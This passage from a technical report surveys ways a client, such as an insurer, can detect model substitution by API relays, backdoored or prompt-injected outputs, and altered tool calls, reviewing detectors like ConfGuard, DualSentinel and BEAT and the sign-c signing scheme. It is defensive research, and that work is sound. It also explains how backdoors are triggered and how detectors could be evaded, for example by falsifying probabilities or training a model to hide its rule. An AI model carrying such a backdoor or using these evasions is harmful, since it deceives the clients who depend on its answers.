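At $q=0.2$, the distance is only 4% of what it would be if the relay replaced every reply. The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of replies, so the insurer would need about 25 times as many, or around 6,250 from each route instead of 250.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider would find harder to recognise. It uses ordinary user prompts and requests just one reply to each. The tester, who needs a local copy of the model, generates many replies to the same prompt, typically 100. Every reply gets a score $s$ that measures how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. The test then finds where the service's reply $i$ ranks among the $m$ local ones:

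$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big)$$

The random number $U_i$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its replies are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A different model will often choose tokens that the local model finds unlikely, and its replies will then cluster near the top. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the $n$ ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, depart from an even spread:

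$$\omega^2=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

With a false positive rate of 5% and the same number of API calls, Zhu and colleagues' test detected altered models more often than Gao and colleagues' test, including when only some replies came from the altered model. Their test still squares the deviations, so a small share of substituted replies remains hard to detect. It also works only for models with published weights.

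*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, which compares a service's output, token by token, with that of a trusted reference implementation. A model chooses each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A tester with the weights and the seed can therefore repeat the process and should get almost the same text. *DiFR* contrasts this with the two tests above, which compare distributions without a shared seed.

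A 200-token reply gives 200 comparisons, although they are not independent. In principle, this makes partial substitution much easier to find, since a reply from the wrong model should stand out on its own. The false alarm rate depends on how often two machines running the correct model produce different tokens because of tiny numerical differences. The service also has to use the agreed seed, and an insurer can't enforce this through a relay.

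### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

An insurer that uses a closed model can test it with questions that cheaper models usually get wrong, as Wu and colleagues did with their twenty relays. They used Fisher's exact test to judge whether chance could explain a difference in accuracy between the two routes. They also ran 1,000 simulations of partial substitution for each combination, which show how much the result depends on the cheaper model.

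| Model sold | Secret substitute | Detected at 10% substitution | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

The test raised no false alarms when the simulated relay replaced nothing, but those simulations drew repeatedly on just two collections of official answers. The detection rates are probably optimistic too, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models they tested. A relay that used some other cheap model might be detected less often.

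Luna is hard to detect partly because its training data is more recent than Astra's, so the insurer can't tell the two apart by asking about recent events. The insurer would need to ask questions that test ability instead.

### How many questions reveal substitution on one call in five

Suppose the genuine model answers 95% of the chosen questions correctly, a cheaper model answers 35%, and the relay sends a random 20% of calls to the cheaper one. The relay's accuracy is then

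$$b = 0.8\times 0.95 + 0.2\times 0.35 = 0.83$$

and the insurer has to distinguish 83% from the official $a=0.95$. For a false positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, the number of different questions to send on each route is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[a(1-a)+b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.1886}{0.0144}\approx 103$$

Fisher's exact test is stricter and would need roughly 120. Either number is practical, since the insurer would make fewer than 250 calls in total.

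The number rises quickly if the cheaper model is better at the questions.

| Cheaper model's accuracy | Relay's accuracy | Questions on each route |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 83% | 103 |
| 65% | 89% | 317 |
| 80% | 92% | 1,055 |

If the genuine model always answered the questions correctly and the cheaper one never did, 14 questions would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer. Finding good questions is therefore a better use of effort than sending more of them.

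Repeated attempts add less information than the formula assumes, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Asking the same 20 questions five times each is therefore less informative than asking 100 different ones.

The insurer also has to repeat the test, because a relay may start substituting later. At a 5% false positive rate, twelve monthly tests of an honest relay have a $1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$ chance of raising at least one false alarm. After a first alarm, it is sensible to rerun the test with new questions before accusing anyone.

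The calculation depends most on the assumption that the relay chooses calls at random. A relay could save money without losing customers by sending easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to the genuine model. It would answer every hard test question correctly, however many the insurer asked. Sampling real claims would be a better test of such a relay, though the difference might be small because the cheap model handles easy claims well.

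### What GateScope found at ten gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents GateScope, a set of tests for relays, and applies it to ten commercial services. GateScope uses 55 questions on mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and recent events. The model has to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, and GateScope records features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the answer is correct.

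Lin and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 24 models on replies from the official APIs. On further official replies, the classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.968, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. They also correctly treated five unfamiliar models as unknown. The researchers then asked each relay every question five times, which gave 275 replies per model.

| Model sold | Official API: replies identified as that model | Highest relay | Lowest relay | Relays below 80% |
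|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 13.1% | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 96.0% | 54.9% | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 58.2% | 3 of 6 |

In the lowest GPT-5 result, the classifier recognised only 36 of 275 replies. I think model substitution is the most likely explanation. A result of 70% or 80% is harder to interpret, because a hidden system prompt that made the same model write shorter steps could also lower the score.

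A relay's score could also vary by model. One scored 94.2% for GPT-5 and 58.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the insurer should test the model it buys.

Some of GateScope's other measurements can point to changes other than a swapped model. In one test, the model is told its role and a user's preference at the start of a 25-turn conversation and has to recall them at the end. The official GPT-4o passed both final checks in all five conversations. Through one relay, the model passed one check once and the other twice. Lin and colleagues suggest that the relay may have used a weaker model or silently removed earlier parts of the conversation to save tokens. If an insurer's relay removed earlier messages, even the right model could lose track of the policy excess halfway through a long claim.

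Another relay did better than the official API on the same test with GPT-4o mini, so a relay can differ from the official API without being worse. That relay charged $11.09 for GPT-4o usage that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices. Eight of the ten relays charged exactly the expected amount.

### What the shadow-API study found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied a riskier part of the market, which they call "shadow APIs". These services resell access to closed models, get around the developers' regional restrictions and don't disclose where their access comes from. The team found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models at three of the services between September and December 2025.

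LLMmap identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match in a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 (45.8%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one but differed from it more than expected.

The team tested LLMmap on endpoints it had set up itself. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At those rates, if one endpoint in ten were substituting another model, about 78% of the endpoints LLMmap flagged would be doing so. But the rates apply to relays that replace every answer and otherwise leave the request unchanged. They are a poor guide to partial substitution. A relay can also train or instruct a cheap model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

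In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4o mini was advertised. A reseller would not save money by supplying GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, so a mistake in routing or identification seems more likely than fraud.

Two others are hard to believe as they stand. LLMmap matched the GPT-5 endpoints at two of the services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.3%. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry in its library because the actual model wasn't in it. The result is better evidence that the endpoints' fingerprints differed from GPT-5's than that the replacement was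 GLM-4-9B.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Gao and colleagues' test on several sets of prompts. It found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, while false alarms alone would have produced about three. The test missed 18.7% of known substitutions in their trials, so some of the 26 comparisons without a significant difference may also have involved a different model.

The most useful result for the insurer concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified it correctly at all three services, and Gao and colleagues' test found no difference on the mathematics problems. But on medical exam questions, the model's accuracy fell from 83.8% on Google's API to about 37% at each service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, but they could not confirm this.

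They call a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but say the term does not establish the operator's intent. The evidence also doesn't show who made the change, since each service may have bought access from another reseller that misled it. An insurer that gets worse answers about its insurance claims from a service than from the official API can still complain without having to prove which model was running or who chose it.

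## Detecting a hijacked answer from the output

An insurer that can't tell who altered an answer can still try to detect the alteration when the answer arrives. Tests before deployment miss backdoors mainly because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Checking live answers doesn't require knowing it, because a real message will contain the trigger when the attack happens. Several detectors work through an API. ConfGuard and DualSentinel use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, while BEAT and Chain-of-Scrutiny use only text.

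### ConfGuard and runs of near-certain tokens

Once a model with a backdoor starts writing its target sequence, such as "No further checks are needed", each next word is almost certain, whereas ordinary writing usually leaves several words plausible. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to repetition. In its example, an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model on the whole set three times, so training includes the target sequence 3,000 times but each clean example only three times.

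ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step. It adds one to a counter whenever that probability exceeds 0.99 and otherwise resets the counter to zero. If the count goes above ten, ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the reply.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on backdoored Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure or a writing style, such as the Bible's. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard's true positive rate was between 94% and almost 100%, and its false positive rate was between 1.4% and 18.6%. It added 0.02 seconds to a reply that took 5.42 seconds without it.

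The lower false positive rates are probably too optimistic. Wang and colleagues cut every reply off at 50 tokens, and in two of their three datasets the model had learned to answer with a short sentence naming the chosen option, which left little room for eleven near-certain tokens in a row. When Pang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with their own method on general instructions and news summaries, ConfGuard's average false positive rates were between 16% and 33%.

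ConfGuard also depends on how heavily the attacker trained the backdoor. On one dataset, it detected fewer attacks when the attacker had poisoned a smaller share of the training data. Wang and colleagues think the target appeared too rarely in training for the model to generate it with high confidence.

### How DualSentinel works

DualSentinel, Pang and colleagues' detector, uses the rescaled probabilities $q^t_{(i)}$ of the $k=20$ likeliest tokens. It combines them into an entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was at step $t$:

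$$e^t=-\sum_{i=1}^{k} q^t_{(i)}\ln q^t_{(i)}$$

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ if all twenty are equally likely. A model that chooses between "Hello" at 73% and "Hi" at 27% has an entropy of about 0.58.

Single low entropy values are common in normal text, so DualSentinel looks for a stretch of them, which Pang and colleagues call an "entropy lull". The procedure has four steps.

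1. At each token, it calculates the mean $\mu^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma^t$ of the last $H=5$ entropies.
2. It checks that the mean is low, $\mu^t\le 0.01$, and stable, $|\mu^t-\mu^{t-1}|\le\sigma^{t-1}$.
3. If both conditions hold for $C=6$ steps in a row, it flags the reply and stops it. It also flags a reply that ends after fewer than six such steps, because a short target sequence may already be complete.
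4. It puts a new instruction in front of the prompt, which tells the model to rephrase the request instead of carrying it out. It then runs the model again and reports an attack only if a second lull appears.

The rephrasing instruction changes the task, so a model that hasn't been hijacked should no longer produce a stock phrase from its original answer. Any backdoor trigger or injected instruction is still in the prompt, so a hijacked model should write its target sequence again. If no second lull appears, DualSentinel lets the model answer the original prompt.

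### How certain the model has to be

Pang and colleagues support the 0.01 threshold with a bound. Suppose the likeliest token has a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability. The entropy is highest when the other $k-1$ tokens split the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally, which gives

$$\gamma(\varepsilon)=-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon+\varepsilon\ln(k-1)$$

For $k=20$, the bound reaches the 0.01 threshold at $\varepsilon\approx 0.0009$. The entropy therefore stays at or below the threshold whenever the top token has at least 99.91% of the probability, however the rest is spread. If a single other token has all the rest, about 99.87% is enough. The bound implies that the entropy approaches zero as the model becomes certain, but Pang and colleagues chose 0.01 by experiment.

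Because the threshold applies to the average entropy of five tokens, one slightly uncertain token can break a lull. A token with 99% probability and a single alternative at 1% has an entropy of 0.056. Even if the other four tokens were completely certain, the mean would be 0.0112, which is above the threshold.

For a long target sequence, DualSentinel and ConfGuard look for nearly the same thing. DualSentinel's six steps are overlapping windows of five tokens that together cover ten tokens, while ConfGuard needs a run of eleven. Pang and colleagues nevertheless describe the six steps as a much looser requirement. DualSentinel's real advantages are its rule for replies that end early, which lets it catch short targets, and its second run, which removes some false alarms.

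### What DualSentinel caught

Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, triggered by a word, a phrase, a sentence, or a pair of expressions that both had to appear. They attacked Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B with injected instructions instead, putting three kinds in the user's message and one in the system prompt. The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and XSum, a set of news articles to summarise.

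The main tests used a long target sequence, a refusal of about twenty words. The table shows averages over the eight attacks on each model family.

| Models and prompts | DualSentinel: true positive rate | DualSentinel: false positive rate | ConfGuard: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 96.67% | 13.21% | 32.92% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 96.49% | 4.98% | 17.50% |
| Llama-2, XSum | 96.54% | 5.53% | 22.18% |
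| Qwen2.5, XSum | 99.45% | 3.98% | 16.36% |

ConfGuard caught between 98% and almost 100% of the attacks, slightly more than DualSentinel in every row, but raised two and a half to four times as many false alarms. DualSentinel is the better detector on these figures. But a client that used it with Llama-2 for general instructions would get a false alarm on about one harmless prompt in eight, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it claims "near-zero false positives".

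DualSentinel's advantage over ConfGuard is largest when the target is short. When the target was a phrase of a few words, DualSentinel caught 92.3% of attacks on average, and ConfGuard caught 0.05%. But DualSentinel's rule for short targets applies only when the reply ends during the lull, so a short phrase in the middle of an otherwise normal assessment would probably get past both detectors. Pang and colleagues also tested a target that the model appended to a normal answer. DualSentinel caught 99% of those attacks, but the target was a web address, which is long enough to trigger the main rule.

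The second run accounts for much of the improvement in false alarms. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the false positive rate was above 14% without it and at least halved with it. The second run also adds little time on average, because most replies never need it. On the Qwen models, harmless replies took 0.8% longer, and those that ConfGuard had often misjudged took up to 15% longer. On a commercial API, the client would also pay for the prompt again each time DualSentinel started another run.

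Pang and colleagues tested only two kinds of prompt injection on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other two seldom worked on these models, and the researchers could not plant a backdoor without access to the weights. DualSentinel caught between 87% and 100% of the attacks. Its false positive rates were 4.8% and 3.6% on Alpaca, and 0% and 0.4% on XSum. The XSum figures are the best support for the "near-zero" claim. One of the two attacks changed the system prompt, so the test covers part of what a malicious developer could do, but it provides no evidence about a backdoor in a closed model.

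### Why most alarms would be false

A false positive rate of 5% sounds tolerable until the insurer counts how many honest calls it makes. Suppose an attacker has interfered with one call in 10,000. With the rates for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.9649}{0.0001\times 0.9649+0.9999\times 0.0498}\approx\frac{1}{517}$$

In a year with 200,000 calls, the insurer would have 20 attacked calls and catch about 19 of them, but it would also get almost 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 1,660 hours, roughly a full-time job. Staff would see about 500 false alarms for each real one, and might well dismiss the real one too.

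The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take about 30,000 harmless calls with no false alarms, by the same calculation that bounds a model's failure rate. Pang and colleagues' standard test sample had 1,000 prompts.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the insurer had good reason to think that its relay interferes with one call in 100, about one alarm in six would be real. An alarm from DualSentinel multiplies the odds of an attack by about 19, whatever they were before. That is useful evidence if the insurer already suspects the relay, but otherwise it is too weak to justify an accusation.

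The insurer could also make alarms easier to handle by holding automatic payments until someone has looked at the flagged text, and by comparing that text across alarms. A fixed target sequence should appear word for word in several of the flagged passages. The insurer's own stock phrases would recur too, but its staff would recognise those.

### BEAT and triggers that switch off refusals

Some backdoors have no fixed target sequence. With a jailbreak backdoor, for example, the output varies with the harmful request. BEAT, the detector that Yi and colleagues propose, measures the trigger's one consistent effect, which is to stop the model from refusing.

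BEAT uses a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses. It first samples $K=10$ replies to the probe alone, keeping only the first ten words or so of each, because a refusal usually comes at the start. It saves these for later use. When a user's message arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and samples ten more replies. A small language model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and BEAT compares the two sets:

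$$D=\frac{1}{K}\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(v_i,\,v'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the vectors before and after adding the message, $d$ is the distance between two vectors, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing the two sets. $D$ is the average distance under the pairing that makes it smallest. It stays small when the message is ordinary, because the model still refuses the probe, but becomes large when the message contains the trigger, because the model then complies.

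Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6%, and it caught every triggered message when the threshold was set to flag 5% of untriggered ones. Yi and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it, so testing DualSentinel on a backdoored closed model may be more practical than Pang and colleagues suggest.

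BEAT was a little less accurate when the trigger was a sentence structure, because attaching the message to a probe can disrupt that structure. Its AUROC was 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three. When the attacker used 10 poisoned examples instead of 50, the backdoor worked less often and BEAT's AUROC still stayed above 99%.

This is strong evidence for a narrow task that doesn't cover the insurer's main worry. A backdoor that approves every claim from one repair firm doesn't affect refusals, so the model would still refuse the probe and BEAT would miss the backdoor. A provider that monitors for misuse might also suspend the insurer's account, because BEAT attaches a harmful request, such as asking for a program to hack a government database, to every message it checks.

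### Chain-of-Scrutiny and reasoning that contradicts the answer

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier defence that also needs only text. The paper calls its attack a backdoor, although nobody alters the model. A third-party service adds instructions and examples to the user's prompt, so in practice the attacker is a dishonest relay. In most of the tests, the added instruction was to choose option C whenever the question contained the letters "cf".

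The client first asks the question normally, then asks it again with a worked example that shows the model how to interpret the question, consider each option and reach a conclusion. It uses another prompt to check whether the two answers differ, whether the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule, and whether the reasoning contradicts the answer. The client treats any of these as an attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 did this checking.

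One multiple-choice question was about what a person can estimate by comparing an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning identified distance (option D) as something the comparison could help estimate, but its final answer was the object's size (option C). A reader can notice this mismatch without technical knowledge.

On multiple-choice questions, the method caught 71.5% to 95% of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. Its false positive rate ranged from 3% on easier science questions to 77% on mathematics. Even without an attack, models often change their answer when they reason step by step, and the method treats the change as a sign of attack. Li and colleagues suggest looking only for contradictions within the reasoned reply, which would reduce false positives but miss some attacks.

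Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplied a plausible line of reasoning for the false answer. On two tasks, the detection rate was then between 38% and 77%, with almost no false alarms. They did not test backdoors trained into the weights. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The idea is still relevant because it does not require a fixed sentence. Suppose the assistant's reasoning subtracts the €300 excess from the €2,450 invoice to get €2,150, while its answer is €1,905. This contradiction is easy to find. But if the hidden instruction is to reduce the invoice by 10% first, the model can include that step in its reasoning, and €1,905 follows correctly from the false premise.

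### What each detector covers

| | ConfGuard | DualSentinel | BEAT | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack it looks for | long fixed text from a backdoor | fixed text from a backdoor or injected instruction | a trigger that switches off refusals | an answer that reasoning does not support |
| What the client must receive | the top token's probability | the top 20 probabilities | text | text |
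| Extra work | almost none | another run if a lull appears | ten short replies per message | a reasoned answer and a check of it |
| True positive rate | 94–100% | 96–99% | 100% | 72–95% |
| False positive rate | 1–19% | 4–13% | 5%, set in advance | 3–77% |

The percentages come from each detector's own paper and from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the four detectors. DualSentinel's percentages cover only the long target. The insurer would have to choose a detector based on the attack it fears, and none of the four covers every attack that matters to it.

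### Attacks that leave no lull

The entropy lull appears because the attacker wants the model to output particular words. A developer who lowers payouts for some customers doesn't need specific wording. The model can phrase each assessment freely and change only the amount, which takes a few tokens. The rest of the reply has normal entropy, so DualSentinel does not flag it.

The model's confidence in the amount alone wouldn't reveal a hijack, because a model that has worked out a sum correctly is also nearly certain of the next digit. A model is likewise highly confident whether it is copying the account number from the policy record or, if hijacked, writing the false one. A longer account number might trigger the first check whether or not the model is hijacked.

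Tool calls probably make false alarms more likely because they consist mostly of fixed field names and copied values. A legitimate call to "look up policy" could therefore contain a long run of near-certain tokens. The rephrasing instruction might remove some of these false alarms, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues tested tool calls.

An attacker who knows about the detector could also train the model on many ways to say that a claim needs no checks, rather than on one exact sentence. The model would then often have more than one plausible next word as it writes. Pang and colleagues did not test DualSentinel against attackers trying to evade it, so their detection rates apply to attackers who take no precautions.

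### Who reports the probabilities

ConfGuard and DualSentinel work only if the reported probabilities are the ones the model computed. Wang and colleagues describe a user who detects a malicious provider by checking the probabilities its API returns. But a provider willing to backdoor its model can also falsify them. It could report 90% for tokens the model was certain of, and no lull would appear. A relay that edits replies can do the same.

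The API lists the tokens along with their probabilities, so a relay that changes the text but not the list will leave a mismatch. The client can also repeat a prompt and compare how often a reply appears with its reported probability. If the provider reports 90% for each of ten tokens, the whole sequence should appear about 35% of the time, and the chance of seeing it in ten replies out of ten would be about one in 38,000.

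That check takes many calls and works only if the service samples tokens according to their probabilities. If the service always picks the most likely token, repeated replies will match even when the reported probabilities are accurate. The client would also have to repeat a prompt that contained the trigger, which it would do only if it already suspected the answer.

Even an honest provider may not give the client the model's raw values. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user claims that OpenAI calculates the published probabilities separately and conceals some information about special tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread, and the claim does not suggest an attack.

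DualSentinel's second run has a different weakness, which remains even if the reported probabilities are genuine. A relay that adds an instruction to the insurer's prompt will receive the same prompt again a moment later, with a rephrasing instruction in front. If the relay forwards this second version unchanged, the second lull does not appear and DualSentinel treats the alarm as false. The relay can then attack again when the insurer requests the original answer. Varying the wording of the rephrasing instruction would not hide the repeated prompt.

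BEAT does not use probabilities, but a malicious developer could recognise its probe and make the model refuse it. Li and colleagues' attack prompts told the model to hide the rule it was following and give other reasons. Their detection method often worked anyway, but a developer can also train a model to deceive instead of only instructing it to.

DualSentinel is therefore most useful when the attacker controls the model's behaviour but not the reported numbers. This can happen when an outsider has poisoned the training data, when an insider can edit the weights but not the serving software, or when an honest host runs a malicious developer's weights. It also applies to a channel attacker who can change requests but not replies, as Pang and colleagues define their third party. It offers little protection against a developer that runs its own servers, or a relay that can edit both requests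 and replies.

### Which APIs still return probabilities

In late 2026, the insurer may not receive the token probabilities at all. DualSentinel's experiments used the top 20 candidates at each step, which some older models provide. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* successfully requested 20 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Newer models offer much less access to these probabilities.

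| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | no, in one user's tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes, in the same user's tests |
| Claude models | no, in Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible format |

The GPT-6 entries come from OpenAI's documentation. The Gemini entries come from *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* by J_Kvt, who tried both of Google's APIs.

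Switching off reasoning may not be enough to get log probabilities if the insurer needs replies in a fixed format. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed format. GPT-4.1 returned them even for fixed-format replies. If GPT-6 Sol has the same fault as GPT-5.1, the insurer would lose the probabilities for the replies that its software reads.

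A client can also lose access to log probabilities without warning. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began to return an error. One user wrote that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too, but J_Kvt later found it working. That part of the problem may have been temporary, or J_Kvt may have tested a different version.

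According to the documentation for Pydantic's model-calling software, Google supplies log probabilities only through Vertex AI and only when the whole reply arrives at once. DualSentinel could still check such a reply before the insurer's software acted on it, but it could not save time on attacked calls by stopping the model partway through the target sequence.

Pang and colleagues tested models that answer directly, so if providers made the probabilities available again, somebody would have to repeat the experiments on reasoning models. A reasoning model may have worked out its answer before it writes the first visible word, so an honest reply could have long stretches of low entropy and set off many more false alarms.

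## Signed messages, attested relays and checks in the client

A detector has to infer from an answer's wording or token probabilities whether someone interfered with it. If the model's server signs its reply, the insurer can check directly whether anyone changed the signed parts on the way, however plausible the change looks. Protected hardware goes further and keeps the relay's operator from reading or editing the messages, but neither technique protects against a malicious developer.

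### How sign-c signs a tool call

Luo and colleagues, who built the relay that altered tool calls unnoticed, also propose a defence called sign-c. It resembles DKIM, the standard that lets a mail server sign selected parts of an email so that the recipient can check them after other servers have handled it. In sign-c, a gateway on the provider's side signs the model's output, and a small local program, the shim, checks the signature before the client's software acts on the output.

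1. The shim signs the insurer's request and sends it to the relay.
2. The relay reads the model name and forwards the request to the provider.
3. The gateway checks the shim's signature and passes the request to the model.
4. The gateway reduces the model's reply to a canonical form, which contains only the parts that cause actions, and signs a statement about it.
5. The shim reduces the reply it received to the same form. It releases the tool call only if the result matches the signed statement.

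The canonical form, written $\kappa(c)$, lists the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and adds the code that gives the model's reason for stopping. For a request $q$ in turn $t$ of session $s$, the gateway signs

$$b = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. If the reply reaches the insurer with the action part $c'$ and the signature $\sigma$, the shim accepts it only if

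$$\mathrm{Vrfy}_{pk}(b,\sigma)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad b = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c')) \rangle$$

The first condition checks the signature with the gateway's public key, $pk$. The second checks that the statement describes this reply to this request, so a relay can't reuse a genuine signed payment from an earlier claim.

Suppose the model requests the burst-pipe payment in this form:

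```
{"id":"p1","name":"issue_payment","arguments":{"claim":"4471","account":"A-88","amount":2150}}
```

An honest relay's software may read the message and write it out again with different spacing and a different order of fields:

```
{ "name": "issue_payment", "id": "p1",
  "arguments": { "amount": 2150, "account": "A-88", "claim": "4471" } }
```

The canonical form ignores spacing and field order, so both versions have the same fingerprint and the shim accepts the second. A signature over the exact characters would fail on the second version, and the insurer would reject a legitimate reply. If the relay changes the account to B-13, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the relay can't sign a new statement because it doesn't have the gateway's private key.

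A relay could instead delete the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. Pinning prevents this by storing in the shim the provider's public key and the rule that every reply on this route must carry a signature. The shim then treats an unsigned reply as an attack. It has to get both the key and the rule from a source the relay doesn't control, either directly from the provider's website or in the shim's signed installation file. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the insurer would notice the outage.

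The relay can still read signed messages, so Luo and colleagues add an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway but leaves the model name readable for routing.

### What the sign-c tests showed

sign-c rejected all the altered replies that Luo and colleagues replayed from 353 programming exercises and 58 Django bug fixes, and accepted the clean originals. It also accepted all 694 legitimate replies that the shim checked on AgentDojo, a set of banking, workplace, messaging and travel tasks for agents.

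The signing, checking and encryption took a median of 2.97 milliseconds. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to reply, which gives the reported overhead of 0.0167%. For a one-second reply, the same work would add about 0.3%, still too little for a claims handler to notice.

Rejecting a reply stops the harmful action but can leave the task unfinished. Under attack, agents with sign-c completed 80.9% of the AgentDojo tasks on average, compared with 87.2% without an attack.

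The false-rejection result covers a narrow range of reformatting. By the usual calculation, 694 clean replies put the upper bound on the false-rejection rate at about 0.4%, but the variety of the replies matters more than their number, because a false rejection would come from reformatting that the canonical form doesn't handle. Luo and colleagues tested changes in spacing and field order on one relay program, new-api. They didn't test relays that reassemble a reply from the pieces in which it arrives or that convert between providers' formats, and commercial relays do both.

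They also ran the signing gateway themselves, on the same relay that carried out the attack. The measurements show that the cryptography works with little overhead. But no model provider took part, so the measurements don't show how a provider would protect its signing key or replace a stolen one.

The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a relay could change "pay €2,150" to "pay €1,905" in a recommendation that a handler reads. The insurer could prevent this by having the model submit its recommendation through a tool call, which the gateway would sign. The signature doesn't cover token counts either, so a relay could still inflate its bill.

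Protection against a swapped model is less certain. Luo and colleagues state that a reply from a model the client hasn't pinned would fail verification because it has a different key, but also that a provider needs only one key pair. If OpenAI used one key for all its models, a reply from GPT-6 Luna would carry a valid signature even though the insurer had paid for GPT-6 Astra. The signed request might reveal the swap if the signature covers the model name.

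Luo and colleagues define the canonical form by tool calls and the reason for stopping, so it is also unclear whether adding an instruction to the prompt would break the request's signature. With the optional encryption, the gateway would reject any changed message body, including one with an added instruction.

### Whether any major developer signs its replies

As of late 2026, no major developer appears to sign its API replies. Liu and colleagues wrote in April that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that, according to their full paper, neither the major providers' tool-calling APIs nor the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, had a working way to sign tool-call arguments.

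Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether the calls matched the model's output. Every call with an inserted command was in a valid format, as were 99.6% of those with a swapped software package. A permission prompt could still have stopped some of these calls from running.

Wu and colleagues tested twenty relays more recently, in October. They report that signatures and attested forwarding need support that the relays' ordinary APIs didn't offer. This is weaker evidence about developers, because a relay can drop a signature the developer supplied. Some smaller companies do offer signed replies. Phala, for example, sells signed receipts for models it hosts.

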